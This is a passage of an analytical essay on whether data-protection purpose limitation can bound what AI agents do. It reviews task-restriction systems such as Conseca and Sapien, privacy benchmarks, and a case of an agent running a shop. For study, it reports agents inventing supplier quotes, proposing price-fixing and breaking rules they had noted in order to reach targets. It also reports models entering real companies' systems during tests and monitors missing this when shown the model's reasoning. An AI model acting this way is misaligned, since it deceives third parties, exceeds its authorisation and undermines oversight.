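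Navaie's goal-change check would stop an agent when its plan moves beyond the recorded purpose. In Navaie's example, a user asks an agent to schedule a follow-up appointment with a doctor. The agent notices diabetes in an attached note and labels the message "endocrinology" to help sort future mail. A program can detect that the agent is trying to add a label when its task was to schedule an appointment, but a change of purpose is harder to detect when the tool stays the same. For example, an agent that searches a mailbox for "Lisbon hotel" might be looking for the conference rate or for details of a holiday with a former partner.

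### What a model must judge

Deciding what is customary, how close a link is, and what a colleague would expect requires interpreting language and circumstances. A language model can do this for every tool call, but different models may disagree. In a study by He and colleagues, five models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases.

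He and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy, a quantity that is zero when everyone agrees and grows as opinions divide more evenly. If *P(y)* is the share of models that give the answer *y*, the disagreement is

*D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)*

With base-2 logarithms, the disagreement among five models is 0 if they all agree, about 0.72 if one differs from the other four, and about 0.97 if they split three to two.

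For the five rules that caused the most disagreement, He and colleagues told the models to follow one of 12 methods of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly or considering its purpose. Disagreement was generally highest, or close to it, when the models received no such instruction. This gives some support to the idea that a list of legal questions would make an agent's decisions more consistent, but the study did not test the five compatibility factors, and its models were older and weaker than current ones.

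A developer could have several models judge a proposed action separately, and have the assistant ask the employee whenever their disagreement *D* exceeded a chosen limit. The models might split over the loyalty number but probably not over the conference invitation. But agreement does not show that the models are right. The five models tended to read rules broadly, and if models read tasks the same way, they might all approve a search that the employee would reject.

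### What needs a person

Only the employee can say whether €600 is for the whole stay, or whether a credit account is worth the discount. The employee or the company must also decide in advance how much the assistant may spend alone and which kinds of data it must never send. Kochar and colleagues suggest grouping decisions by how sensitive the data is, how large the consequences are and whether the decision is reversible.

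People have learned to click "agree" on websites without reading, and an employee tired of too many questions might approve a credit application the same way. The assistant should collect minor questions into one message, ask about serious actions separately, and name the exact action, its cost and who would receive any data. Even careful approval covers only the employee's own interests. Before sending a hotel something a colleague wrote in confidence, the assistant still has to consider what the colleague would expect.

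Code can gradually take over some decisions from people. Caputo and Kolt and colleagues discuss systems that use earlier decisions as precedents, as courts do. If the employee says once that the assistant may look for loyalty numbers in messages from hotel chains, a program can allow that search on the next trip. The assistant should record the circumstances along with the answer, because permission to search for a hotel's loyalty number does not obviously extend to a pharmacy's.

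## Systems that restrict an agent to its current task

A program can block every payment over €600, but someone has to set that limit first, and few people would list limits before each task. Since 2025, computer security researchers have built systems in which a language model writes the limits from the user's request and ordinary software enforces them. The researchers mainly want to stop agents that misread a task or follow instructions planted by an outsider, but their method resembles purpose limitation because the system works out what the task covers and checks each tool call against it.

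### Least privilege and fixed permissions

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access it needs. This is easy to apply to a program that always does the same work, such as a backup program that reads files and writes to one disk. An agent's work changes with each request, so its permissions have to change too.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists least privilege first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It describes the principle as one of the clearest areas of emerging agreement, although it is not yet an enforceable regulation. Organisations that deploy agents should decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and cloud providers should supply isolated environments with restricted access to files and the network.

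Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, use two requests to explain why a fixed list of permissions fails for a general assistant. The assistant should send money when the user says "refund the person who sent me money last week", but not when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. If the list includes payments, money could be stolen while the assistant summarizes the inbox, and if it excludes them, the assistant cannot make the refund. The only purpose anyone can fix in advance for such an assistant is to do what the user asks, which is as uninformative as "marketing purposes" in a privacy notice.

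### Conseca: a policy for each task

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, proposed a system called Conseca that writes a new policy for every request. It works in four steps:

1. The developer decides which information to trust. In the prototype this includes the user's name, the date, email addresses and the names of files and folders, but not the contents of messages, which outsiders can write.
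2. A language model reads the request, the trusted information and the tools' documentation. It writes a task-specific policy that states which calls the agent may make, with which details, and why.
3. The agent proposes a call, and ordinary code compares it with the policy.
4. The code either lets the call through or returns the reason for refusing it, so that the agent can try something else.

Suppose Alice asks an agent to answer any urgent emails about work. A model writes a policy that lets the agent send messages from her account, but only to addresses at her company and only with the word "urgent" in the subject line. The policy forbids deleting emails because the task does not involve deletion. The model never reads the mailbox, so nothing in a message can change the policy.

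Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks on a simulated office computer, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model. They ran each set-up five times and compared it with two fixed policies:

| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Refused the inappropriate action? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes to anything | 0 | Yes |
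| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column comes from a single planted email, in which an employee asked for certain messages to be forwarded. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. One planted request is weak evidence of security in general, but it shows Conseca allowing an action for one task and blocking it for another.

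Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge two basic limits. A policy is only as good as the model's understanding of the user's preferences, social norms and the steps a task needs. The model also has too little context to anticipate what some tasks will involve, such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". The prototype judges each call separately, so a policy that allows one email would allow any number of them.

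A model may also write a different policy each time. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) had models write policies for the same functions several times. The policies' average similarity was only about 0.76, with 0.91 for structure and 0.60 for meaning. In their alternative, CSAgent, developers prepare policies in advance for each function and each likely user intention, so a model only has to recognise the user's intention while the agent is working.

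CSAgent blocked more than 99.36% of attacks in tests on three benchmarks, but performance on ordinary tasks fell by 9.33%. Developers can review its policies before anyone relies on them, and similar requests are more likely to get the same answer. Like the UK's fixed list of compatible purposes, however, policies written in advance do not account for details that nobody foresaw.

### Intent certificates

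Zhu and Wang's authorisation system uses a short-lived intent certificate, which can reduce an agent's permissions but never add to them. The certificate lists the kinds of action the request calls for, such as reading or deleting, and the kinds it rules out. It also names the records the agent may access, sets limits on the effects of its actions, and gives the system's confidence in its interpretation of the request.

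The system uses the certificate twice. Before the model plans, the system hides the tools that the request does not need, so an agent asked to summarise records never sees the export tool. The system then checks the details of each call the model proposes. If the user asked for "a new entry for yesterday with amount 23.50", a call that creates an entry for 2350 fails even though creating entries is allowed.

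If a call fails this check, the system refuses it or asks the user a question. If the call passes, the system may run it immediately, save it as a draft, calculate its effects before running it, or ask for confirmation. Deleting and exporting always need some form of review.

Zhu and Wang ran 34 invented tasks three times with each of three open-weight models, for a total of 306 trials. In 198 of them, the request was ambiguous or the trial included an attempt to push the agent beyond it. The system carried out no unsafe action in these trials, but it accepted 40 unsafe drafts that a person might later have approved. In 24 of the 40, the agent had inflated an amount and the certificate's limits were missing or too loose to catch it.

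The other 108 trials were ordinary requests, and the system completed none of them without review. It produced a usable draft in 36, and most of the rest failed because the models wrote malformed calls. A system that finishes nothing by itself will carry out few harmful actions, so the zero is weaker evidence about how well the certificates work than the 40 drafts are.

In a separate test of 55 requests, the models identified the right kind of action 73% to 85% of the time, but the right records only 18% to 58% of the time. They could usually tell that a request was about deletion but often failed to record exactly what the agent could delete, which resembles the difference between a general and a specified purpose. Zhu and Wang also rescored the trials with stricter rules about missing limits. Those rules would have stopped all 40 unsafe drafts, but would also have reduced the share of ordinary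 requests that ended in a usable draft from 33% to 14%.

### Sapien: policies that depend on earlier steps

Neither a task-specific list of tools nor limits taken from the request are enough for the refund. The request does not name the recipient or the amount, and the agent learns them only when it reads the transaction history. The possible policies differ in what they permit:

| What the policy limits | What it permits for the refund |
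|---|---|
| Tools, by a fixed list | Payments during every task, including inbox summaries |
| Tools, by a list for this task | Any amount to any account |
| Tools and details given in the request | Still any amount to any account |
| Tools, details and earlier results | A payment to someone who sent money last week, for an amount in last week's transactions |

Sapien, built mainly by researchers at Google, can enforce the policy in the last row. As in Conseca, a language model writes the policy from the request and the tools' documentation before the agent starts, but in Sapien the policy describes whole sequences of calls. Sapien permits a proposed call only if the calls made so far, followed by the proposed one, form the beginning of a sequence that the policy allows. Sapien therefore blocks a payment if the agent has not yet listed the transactions. Once the agent has listed them, Sapien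 compares the proposed recipient and amount with the list.

The policy can allow many sequences of actions, so it can pass an agent that a strict audit under the planning definition would fail for opening a few irrelevant messages first.

Sapien handles requests like "do the tasks on my TODO list" by leaving a gap in the policy. Once the agent has fetched the list, the model writes a further policy for the tasks on it. This is reasonable when the user has chosen to let that page set the agent's tasks, but anyone who can edit the page can then change the agent's mandate. Some limits require judgement, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. For these, Sapien asks a separate model a yes-or-no question and shows it only the texts it has to compare.

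Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models on two collections of tasks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in areas such as banking and travel. Toolathlon has 108 longer ones, which often take dozens of steps and draw on more than 600 tools. They paired the tasks with harmful goals outside them and assumed the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent. They then asked whether the policy left any sequence of calls that would achieve the goal. The results are the shares of cases in which it did not:

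| Test | List of tools for the task | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 cases per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 40 cases per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Toolathlon, all 212 cases, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Many of the harmful goals in AgentDojo need a tool that the task does not, so even a simple list of allowed tools rules them out. In Toolathlon, the harmful goals use the same tools as the task, and checking earlier steps helps much more. These figures do not measure how often attacks succeed in practice, since a model may also resist an attack on its own.

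Sapien slightly reduced the number of tasks that agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents. On a subset of Toolathlon, they completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 for unrestricted agents. They were also slower, taking an average of 679 seconds per task on the full Toolathlon set instead of 548. On AgentDojo, writing the policy took up most of the time.

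More than 80% of the harmful goals that remained possible in each collection depended on the meaning of content, usually what the agent wrote in a file or message. Code can more easily check that an email goes to the right person than that it is honest. On AgentDojo, another 16% remained possible because Sapien often leaves reading unrestricted when the request does not specify what to read. This matters more for privacy than one would guess from that percentage, because an agent could obey a strict rule on payments and still read ten years of email to find the recipient.

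### Do agents use only the data they need?

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents minimise data, which it defines as using potentially sensitive information only if it is necessary to complete the task. Its 246 tasks are set on copies of a discussion forum, a shop and a code-sharing site. In one task, a conversation about new code also mentions a colleague's upcoming absence. The agent should approve the code with a short comment, but it repeated the information about the absence in public.

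Agents disclosed irrelevant sensitive information in 12% to 46% of the tasks, depending on the model. The models did better when Zharmagambetov and colleagues simply asked them whether a disclosure was appropriate, so a model may protect privacy less well in practice than its answers suggest.

AgentDAM examined only what agents disclosed, whereas *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents read, in 1,182 cases based on the GDPR's principle of data minimisation. Each case defined the minimum data that the task required, which included an item only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. A case could have several valid minimums, which avoids the problem of the shop that needs either an email address or a telephone number. The agent always had a narrow way to get what it needed, such as requesting two laboratory results instead of a patient's whole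 record.

All ten agents sometimes took more data than the task required, from 6.8% of cases for a small Llama model to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to collect more unnecessary data (rank correlation 0.82), although every task could be completed without it. GPT-5.1 completed nearly as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 but took unnecessary data in only 21% of cases. Instructing the agents to respect privacy prevented only a small fraction of the excess.

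### Contextual integrity

An agent may need to share information to complete its task and still have reason not to. For example, a hotel may refuse a refund without a medical explanation, so an agent seeking the refund would need to share a colleague's diagnosis, which the colleague may have revealed in confidence. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity accounts for this because it holds that information should follow the norms of its setting, including the conditions for passing it on.

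When a patient tells a doctor about their depression, the flow of information follows the norms of medicine. If the doctor's assistant tells the patient's employer, the type of information and the person it describes are the same, but the recipient and the condition under which it is shared have changed, so the flow is no longer appropriate.

The newest test, *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), compares contextual integrity directly with data minimisation. It gave five models 389 tasks in working email, chat and calendar software filled with invented records. Without safeguards, the agents disclosed protected information in 46.8% of tasks on average, ranging from 33.4% for GPT-5.4 to 58.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Stronger models have since appeared, so current agents may do better.

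They then added an auditor, a second model that records what the agent reads as a list of possible flows. Before the agent sends anything, the auditor allows each flow, blocks it or replaces it with something more general. Wang and Zhang gave it one of three questions to apply:

| Protection | Tasks with a disclosure | Average helpfulness, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 2.60 |
| General instruction to respect privacy | 43.0% | 2.64 |
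| Auditor: does this identify someone other than the user? | 26.5% | 2.55 |
| Auditor: is this necessary for the task? | 19.7% | 2.59 |
| Auditor: is this appropriate for this recipient and purpose? | 17.8% | 2.59 |

How the rule was applied mattered more than whether it was based on necessity or contextual integrity, which made little difference. When Wang and Zhang gave agents the same three questions as instructions, without an auditor, the disclosure rate still averaged 40.7%. The auditor had little effect on what the agents read. They received 79.2% of the protected facts without it and 74.2% when it applied contextual integrity.

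### Do models judge information as people do?

Evidence on this is limited. Three models scored the disclosures in AgentPrivArena, and no person had yet checked the scores. The models agreed least under contextual integrity, the criterion that did best. Even full agreement among the models would not show that people would score the disclosures the same way.

Other work gives reasons for doubt. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that models' judgements about privacy norms change with small variations, and that larger models and deeper reasoning have not solved the problem for agents in companies. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) simulated conversations in which one model held private information and another tried to obtain it. The models shared the information with people who were entitled to it and needed it, but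 also with people who were not.

*PerceptFence* (2026) describes research on smart-home devices in which users' views on passing data to another company depended on the recipient and the stated purpose. An auditor that checks only the type of data would miss the recipient and the purpose.

### Comparison with the legal tests

A Conseca policy or an intent certificate largely serves as a purpose specification, because it turns a short request into a statement that excludes something. The certificate's expiry resembles the legal limit on how long personal data may be stored. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that these systems combine, whether the user authorised the objective and whether each action serves it. The same command to delete a file can be a legitimate clean-up or a violation, depending on who gave it and why.

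The check before each call is mostly what the Article 29 Working Party called a formal assessment. The objection that companies will word their purposes broadly is weaker here, because the agent does not write the policy that restricts it. The objection that formal assessments are too rigid still applies. One Sapien policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed "London Luxury". In another case, a check rejected a change to a "standing order" for rent because the bank's records stored it as a single payment.

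The systems apply the necessity test only in part. Zhu and Wang describe an ideal policy *P* as the one that leaves the agent the fewest possible effects while remaining useful enough:

minimise *|Effects(P)|* subject to *Utility(P) ≥ θ*

where *θ* is the lowest acceptable usefulness, and *P* must also stay within the agent's existing permissions. This is close to choosing the least intrusive sufficient means, except that it counts effects without considering how serious they are. Sending a colleague's diagnosis and sending a meeting time would each count as one. Kochar and colleagues list a related problem as unsolved, which is how to give an agent minimal access when nobody yet knows exactly what data it needs, without burdening the user.

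Most of these systems also do not account for consequences to third parties. Sapien does not evaluate the request itself, so a user who asks for a fraudulent email gets a policy that allows one. The framework by Siu and colleagues would stop an agent from opening another user's calendar without permission, but it does not cover the effects on a person whose details the agent may lawfully read. Wang and Zhang's auditor comes closest to the legal test because it takes into account whom a fact is about and who will receive it.

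All of these limits depend on how specific the request is. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request such as "handle my inbox" produces a broad policy, which may permit harmful calls. Even "reply to Bob" is ambiguous if two people called Bob have written, and Sapien then permits a reply to either. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect the ambiguity and ask the user before writing the policy.

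## Where purpose tests fail for open-ended tasks

A vague request leads to a broad policy because whoever writes the policy has little reason to exclude anything. Many useful requests are vague. In an open-ended task, nobody can specify the steps, the means or the end point beforehand, often because finding them is part of the work.

Suppose the owner of a small online kitchenware shop tells an agent to "increase my shop's sales this quarter". The agent can read orders and customers' emails, change prices and product pages, write to customers and suppliers, and spend an advertising budget. The instruction has an end date, but it specifies neither a sales target nor how to increase sales. There are seven objections to using the tests of purpose limitation to decide what this agent may do.

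### Almost everything is relevant to a broad aim

The first objection concerns the link between an action and the aim:

1. The tests exclude an action if it has no real link to the aim.
2. Almost any action or piece of data has some link to a shop's sales.
3. The tests therefore exclude almost nothing.

The second premise is hard to deny. Staff messages may contain ideas for new products, and complaints may explain why customers stopped buying. Falsely telling customers that only two saucepans are left would probably increase saucepan sales. Company lawyers have used broad objects clauses to similar effect.

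There is some evidence that agents use this freedom badly. Andon Labs tests language models by having them run competing vending machine businesses in a simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented quotes from competitors when negotiating with suppliers, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds. Cheaper stock and fewer refunds both served its aim.

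The best reply is that relevance is only one limit. The compatibility test also covers what people expect, the consequences for them and the safeguards, and any of these can count against an action that clearly serves the aim. Staff do not expect an agent to search their messages for product ideas. A false stock notice deceives customers, and an invented quote deceives a supplier. The owner's expectations also rule out some actions. Selling everything at half price would increase sales, but an owner who asks for more sales presumably wants to make money from them.

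On this reply, the conclusion fails but the second premise holds. When an agent's task is to book a hotel, a restaurant reservation can be rejected solely because it has no link to that task, and code can often detect the missing link. When the task is to run the shop, nearly every decision depends on expectations and consequences, which require judgement. The stated aim does very little to determine what the agent may do, and the agent's mandate comes close to a general duty to behave like a decent shop manager.

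### A higher target permits more

The necessity test permits a method if no less intrusive one would achieve the aim. A less intrusive method may be enough for a modest aim but not for an ambitious one. Someone who sets a more ambitious aim can therefore make more intrusive methods necessary.

The argument can be stated exactly. As before, let *Q(a)* be how well method *a* works, *I(a)* how intrusive it is, and *q* the standard the task sets. The least intrusion that is sufficient is

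*I\*(q) = min { I(a) : Q(a) ≥ q }*

Raising *q* can remove methods from the set but never add any, so *I\*(q)* can rise or stay the same but cannot fall. Suppose the shop's agent can choose one of four methods:

| Method | Expected increase in sales | Intrusion, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Better product photographs | 2% | 0 |
| One offer to customers who signed up for offers | 5% | 2 |
| Personal offers based on each customer's past orders | 8% | 5 |
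| Personal offers based on profiles from a data broker | 12% | 9 |

The agent may send one offer to customers who signed up if its target is 4%, analyse everyone's past orders if it is 7%, and buy profiles if it is 10%. The owner's actual instruction has no target. If any increase will do, only the photographs are necessary, but if "increase" means "increase as much as possible", the agent needs the broker's profiles.

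One solution is to cap intrusion regardless of the target, so that the agent may use a method only if *I(a) ≤ c*. If *c* is 5, no permitted method reaches 10%, and the agent must report that it cannot meet the target. The law sets a similar limit in the final weighing of proportionality, and *Schrems v Meta* is probably best understood in the same way.

The limit works, but the owner's aim does not determine the value of *c*, and it would be unwise to let an agent choose that value while under pressure to meet a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tied agents' performance to a business indicator. Each scenario had one version that directly ordered the agent to achieve the result and another that only put it under pressure from the indicator. The rate at which the 12 models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints ranged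 from 0% to 62.8%, and for most models it was at least 25%. In many cases, the model later judged its own conduct unethical. These models are now fairly old, but the result suggests that an agent may know where a limit lies and still exceed it to reach a target.

### Agents may create the expectations that justify them

The third objection concerns reasonable expectations:

1. A use of data is more likely to be compatible if it is customary and people expect it.
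2. People do not yet have settled expectations of an agent that runs a shop.
3. If enough agents do something, it becomes customary and people start to expect it.
4. Agents, or the companies that build them, can therefore make an action acceptable by doing it often.

For example, the shop's agent might show higher prices to customers who rarely compare shops. Most customers would object today. If every online shop did this for five years, customers might still dislike it, but it would hardly be unexpected.

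The Article 29 Working Party accepted that expectations can change, and gave this as one reason to allow flexible further use. But it judged whether a use was predictable from what people expected when the controller collected their data. If a customer gave the shop an address in 2026, later uses are therefore judged by what customers expected in 2026, even if shops' practices have since changed. For uses that customers could not have expected then, the Working Party suggested extra safeguards such as informed consent. On this view, a company should change expectations by telling people about a new use and giving them a choice, not just by repeating the practice.

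The Working Party also considered whether a reasonable person would find a use inappropriate or objectionable. Secretly charging some customers more could fail this test even after the practice became common. Until people form settled expectations of AI agents, the owner can start with what customers expect of a human shop manager.

These replies protect existing customers better than future ones, because people who first use the shop in 2031 will have the expectations common by then. The comparison with a human manager also has gaps, because no manager could read the shop's entire email history in a morning or adjust 5,000 prices every hour. Customers have therefore never had to form a view about a manager who does.

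### Weighing the factors gives no fixed answer

A test is useful to an agent only if people who apply it carefully to the same facts usually reach the same answer. The compatibility test has several factors with no fixed weights, so careful people can disagree. According to the objection, the test is therefore not a usable rule.

Suppose the agent is deciding whether to email an offer to people who once gave the shop an address for a delivery. This example ignores the separate rules on marketing emails. The agent scores each factor from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favour). The link to sales gets +2, the context −2, the nature of the data 0, the consequences −1, and an easy way to opt out +2. The total is +1, so the agent sends the offer. If the context counted double, the total would be −1 and the agent would not send it. The GDPR does not specify which weighting is right.

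The history of the test supports the objection. The Working Party cited studies that found the wording of purpose limitation very open-ended. National authorities, including those in Belgium, Germany and Britain, had applied different tests of incompatibility under nearly identical laws. Some countries also accepted very broad statements of purpose, and the rules on changing a purpose varied considerably. Language models have a similar problem, as He and colleagues found when five models applied the same written rules.

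The Working Party replied that different approaches may still lead to the same result in some cases. It thought rejecting the principle just because countries applied it differently would be "one of the most dangerous pitfalls". Courts apply multi-factor tests in many other areas of law, and people can plan around them because most cases are clear. An agent has an advantage over a court because it can ask the owner when several models disagree.

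This works well for a narrow task, where most steps are either customary or plainly unrelated. With a broad aim, many more steps fall in between. The shop's agent would have to ask the owner about a large share of its ideas, or choose a weighting that the owner might disagree with.

### Whoever describes the purpose controls the result

A controller can make a use of data look compatible with its purpose by describing that purpose broadly. An agent also describes purposes when it divides its goal into smaller ones and plans for each. If a purpose test compares the agent's next action with a purpose the agent wrote, the agent can approve its own actions.

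This need not involve any deception. The shop's agent might reason as follows:

- To increase sales, win back customers who have stopped buying.
- To win them back, find out why they stopped.
- To find out why they stopped, read what they post on social media.

Each step is closely linked to the one before, but few owners who asked for more sales would expect the last one, because a series of such steps can lead far from the original instruction. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a related difficulty with agents that continue to learn, since much of the data that shapes their behaviour may arrive after deployment. There may then be no single original purpose to compare later processing with.

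The best reply is to compare every action with the owner's words instead of the agent's latest subgoal. The law has a similar rule for controllers, since the Working Party did not regard a published purpose as an "absolute reference". Letting the hotel assistant narrow its task, but not widen it, when restating it has the same effect.

The program or person that checks the agent should also treat its explanations with caution. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models entered real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the most serious incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it was given the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. It flagged about 50% when given only the instructions, actions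 and results.

However, hiding the agent's reasoning can remove evidence of harm. In another incident, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it; the actions alone did not look suspicious enough. A checker might do best to assess the actions both with and without the agent's reasoning, and stop them if either assessment raises concern.

Comparing an agent's actions with the original words also helps only if those words rule something out. Reading former customers' social media posts, for example, has a link to "increase my shop's sales". Osmond and Jego would limit the agent's tools instead, but the owner would still have to decide which tools such a broad aim requires.

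### Courts judge later, but agents act now

Courts and authorities usually apply the legal tests after the event, with evidence and arguments from both sides. An agent may choose its next action in seconds, without hearing from anyone who might object. Some actions are irreversible, so a later judgment cannot always repair the harm. Tiffany and colleagues mention agents that have emptied users' inboxes and deleted companies' live databases.

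The usual reply is that software can hold a tool call until someone has assessed it. A shop owner would not want to approve every change to a product page, so the system should sort actions by how easily someone can undo them. The shop's agent could rewrite a product description immediately but hold an email to 2,000 customers for approval. The Spanish authority's guide also singles out irreversible actions, as the law firm Freshfields notes.

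Software cannot work out this division from the instruction alone. Tiffany and colleagues point out that the need for confirmation depends on how reversible an action is and how much risk the user will tolerate, neither of which is clear from the request. Small reversible actions can also add up to something irreversible. The agent can correct a price in a second, but customers who bought at the wrong price have already paid. If it changes prices 50 times a day, it may lose customers' trust for much longer than the quarter.

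More time would not always lead to a better decision either. One of Anthropic's models used roughly 50,000 tokens (fragments of text) considering whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to a separate copy of the model, the copy judged 66% of it to be a sign of a real system. The model in the incident had described only 31% of it that way.

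Pausing an action therefore addresses the objection about speed, but not the one about evidence and argument. A court hears from the person who would be harmed, whereas nobody represents the customers when the shop's agent weighs their interests against its sales target. A second model could argue their side, but it might make the same mistakes as the first.

### An action can serve the aim without being authorised

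The seventh objection is the most serious:

1. The tests concern how well an action fits the aim and whether the aim requires it.
2. An action can fit the aim, and even be the only way to achieve it, when nobody has authorised the agent to take it.
3. Passing the tests therefore does not show that the action is within the mandate.

An action can serve the agent's purpose without being permitted. The shop's agent could raise revenue by agreeing with a rival that neither shop will offer discounts. This kind of price-fixing is generally illegal, so the owner cannot authorise it. The agent might also find a supplier's password in an old email and use it to see which products other shops are ordering. The information would be useful, but only the supplier can grant access to its system.

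Agents in business simulations have proposed fixing prices with competitors. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reproduces an email in which an agent asks a rival vending operator to align prices, at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, so that everyone can keep healthy margins. TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break US competition law but later proposed similar arrangements.

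Anthropic's incidents show the same problem outside a simulation. The models had to find secret information on a fictional company's system and were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. None of the instructions specified which systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic found that the models never stopped pursuing the assigned exercise, so checking only for a departure from the goal would have missed the problem, even though the owners of the real systems had not agreed to take part.

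In one incident, a model found a real company whose name was almost identical to that of its fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that it belonged to the exercise. Anthropic later replayed the moment with changes to what the model could see:

| What Anthropic added | How often the model acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | About 67% |
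| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| A message from the user prohibiting access | 0% |

Some of these actions were only visits to public pages, and with the notice nearly all of them involved only reading. The results still suggest that information about authority affected this model much more than information about the facts. The wording of a question also affected the model's answers. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, the model answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always answered that it did not.

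The effect of a reminder can also fade quickly. Anthropic told another model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it. If an owner writes "never contact our competitors" at the start of the quarter, the agent may give that instruction less weight by week ten.

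#### Rules in the handbook

Many limits on an agent's authority are found in a company's handbook or on the screen of a payment system, rather than in the user's request. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when such a rule prevents them from finishing a task. It uses seven simulated organisations and 97 scenarios in which an agent cannot both achieve the goal and obey the rule. In one type of case, a payment needs two signatures and has only one. The only way to obey the rule is to stop and report that the task is incomplete.

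They tested 12 open models. In some runs they also encouraged persistence by telling the agent to see the task through, and by sending it back to work if it stopped early. The table shows how often the agents broke the rule, averaged over the 12 models:

| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

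Agents that broke a rule in a document had nearly always seen the rule first. In 98.3% of these violations with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample of these violations, 89% of the agents had written the rule down before breaking it, and they most often cited the user's goal as the reason. The behaviour is not inevitable, since with persistence GLM 5.3 broke the document rule in 1.0% of its runs, compared with 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

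This is close to what the objection predicts, because the agents treated the purpose as a reason to override a limit on their authority. The benchmark is designed to make full success impossible, so its percentages do not measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

#### Adding a test of authority

A defender of purpose limitation can reply that, besides fit and necessity, the law requires a purpose to be legitimate and every use of data to have a legal ground. A faithful adaptation would therefore include a separate test of authority. Before an agent enters a system, signs an agreement or spends someone's money, it would have to identify who granted permission and confirm that the permission covers the action.

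This reply is sound, but it means the purpose tests are not enough by themselves. The legitimacy test excludes price-fixing because the law already forbids it. The test does not show whether the owner wants the agent to take out a loan for more stock, which is lawful and may be good for sales. The agent has to find that out from a spending limit or a contract, or by asking the owner.

### Is there a fundamental mismatch?

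The lawyers Mark Fenwick, Paulius Jurcys and Timo Minssen draw a much broader conclusion from these difficulties in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (September 2026). They see a growing mismatch between autonomous agents and laws such as the GDPR, and argue that purpose limitation becomes "functionally obsolete" when nobody can determine an agent's intent in advance. *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws*, published in the National Law Review in August 2026, had already made the same argument.

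The argument that purpose tests fail for open-ended tasks rests mainly on the premises that the GDPR requires a controller to state its purpose before it collects data, and that nobody can predict what an agent will do or which data it will gather. For example, if an agent browses the web to "find the top 10 trending items on Amazon" and chooses its own route, the controller cannot know beforehand whether the agent will come across personal data.

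This example is mistaken because a purpose is different from the steps towards it. The GDPR requires a controller to specify the purpose in advance, but not to list every page its agent will visit. Finding ten popular products is a fairly specific purpose with a clear end point, and most personal data would be unnecessary for it. The controller could tell the agent to discard reviewers' names, whichever pages it visits.

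The argument is stronger for the National Law Review's other example, an agent that counts a user's steps and later infers their mental health or a heart condition. This is a new use of the data, which the user may not have foreseen. But purpose limitation still fairly clearly prohibits it unless the user agrees. The problem is enforcement rather than the meaning of the rule, since nobody may notice the inference in time.

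Defenders of the GDPR might reply, as the National Law Review article also describes, that a controller can comply by declaring a broad objective at the start. This would be a poor defence, since the ICO already counts overly broad purposes among the risks of agents. The law professor Ana Beduschi offers a better one in the University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, arguing that agents do not make the GDPR obsolete, because they remain tools that people and organisations deploy. As agents become more autonomous, Beduschi wants oversight to move from human involvement in individual steps to continuous supervision of the whole system, with the power to adjust or stop it.

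Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen are closer to Beduschi than the word "mismatch" suggests. They recommend replacing static policies with controls that operate while the agent runs, and Beduschi recommends much the same. Such controls need a standard, and a stated purpose is an obvious candidate. If purpose limitation were meaningless for agents, it would be hard to say what the controls should enforce.

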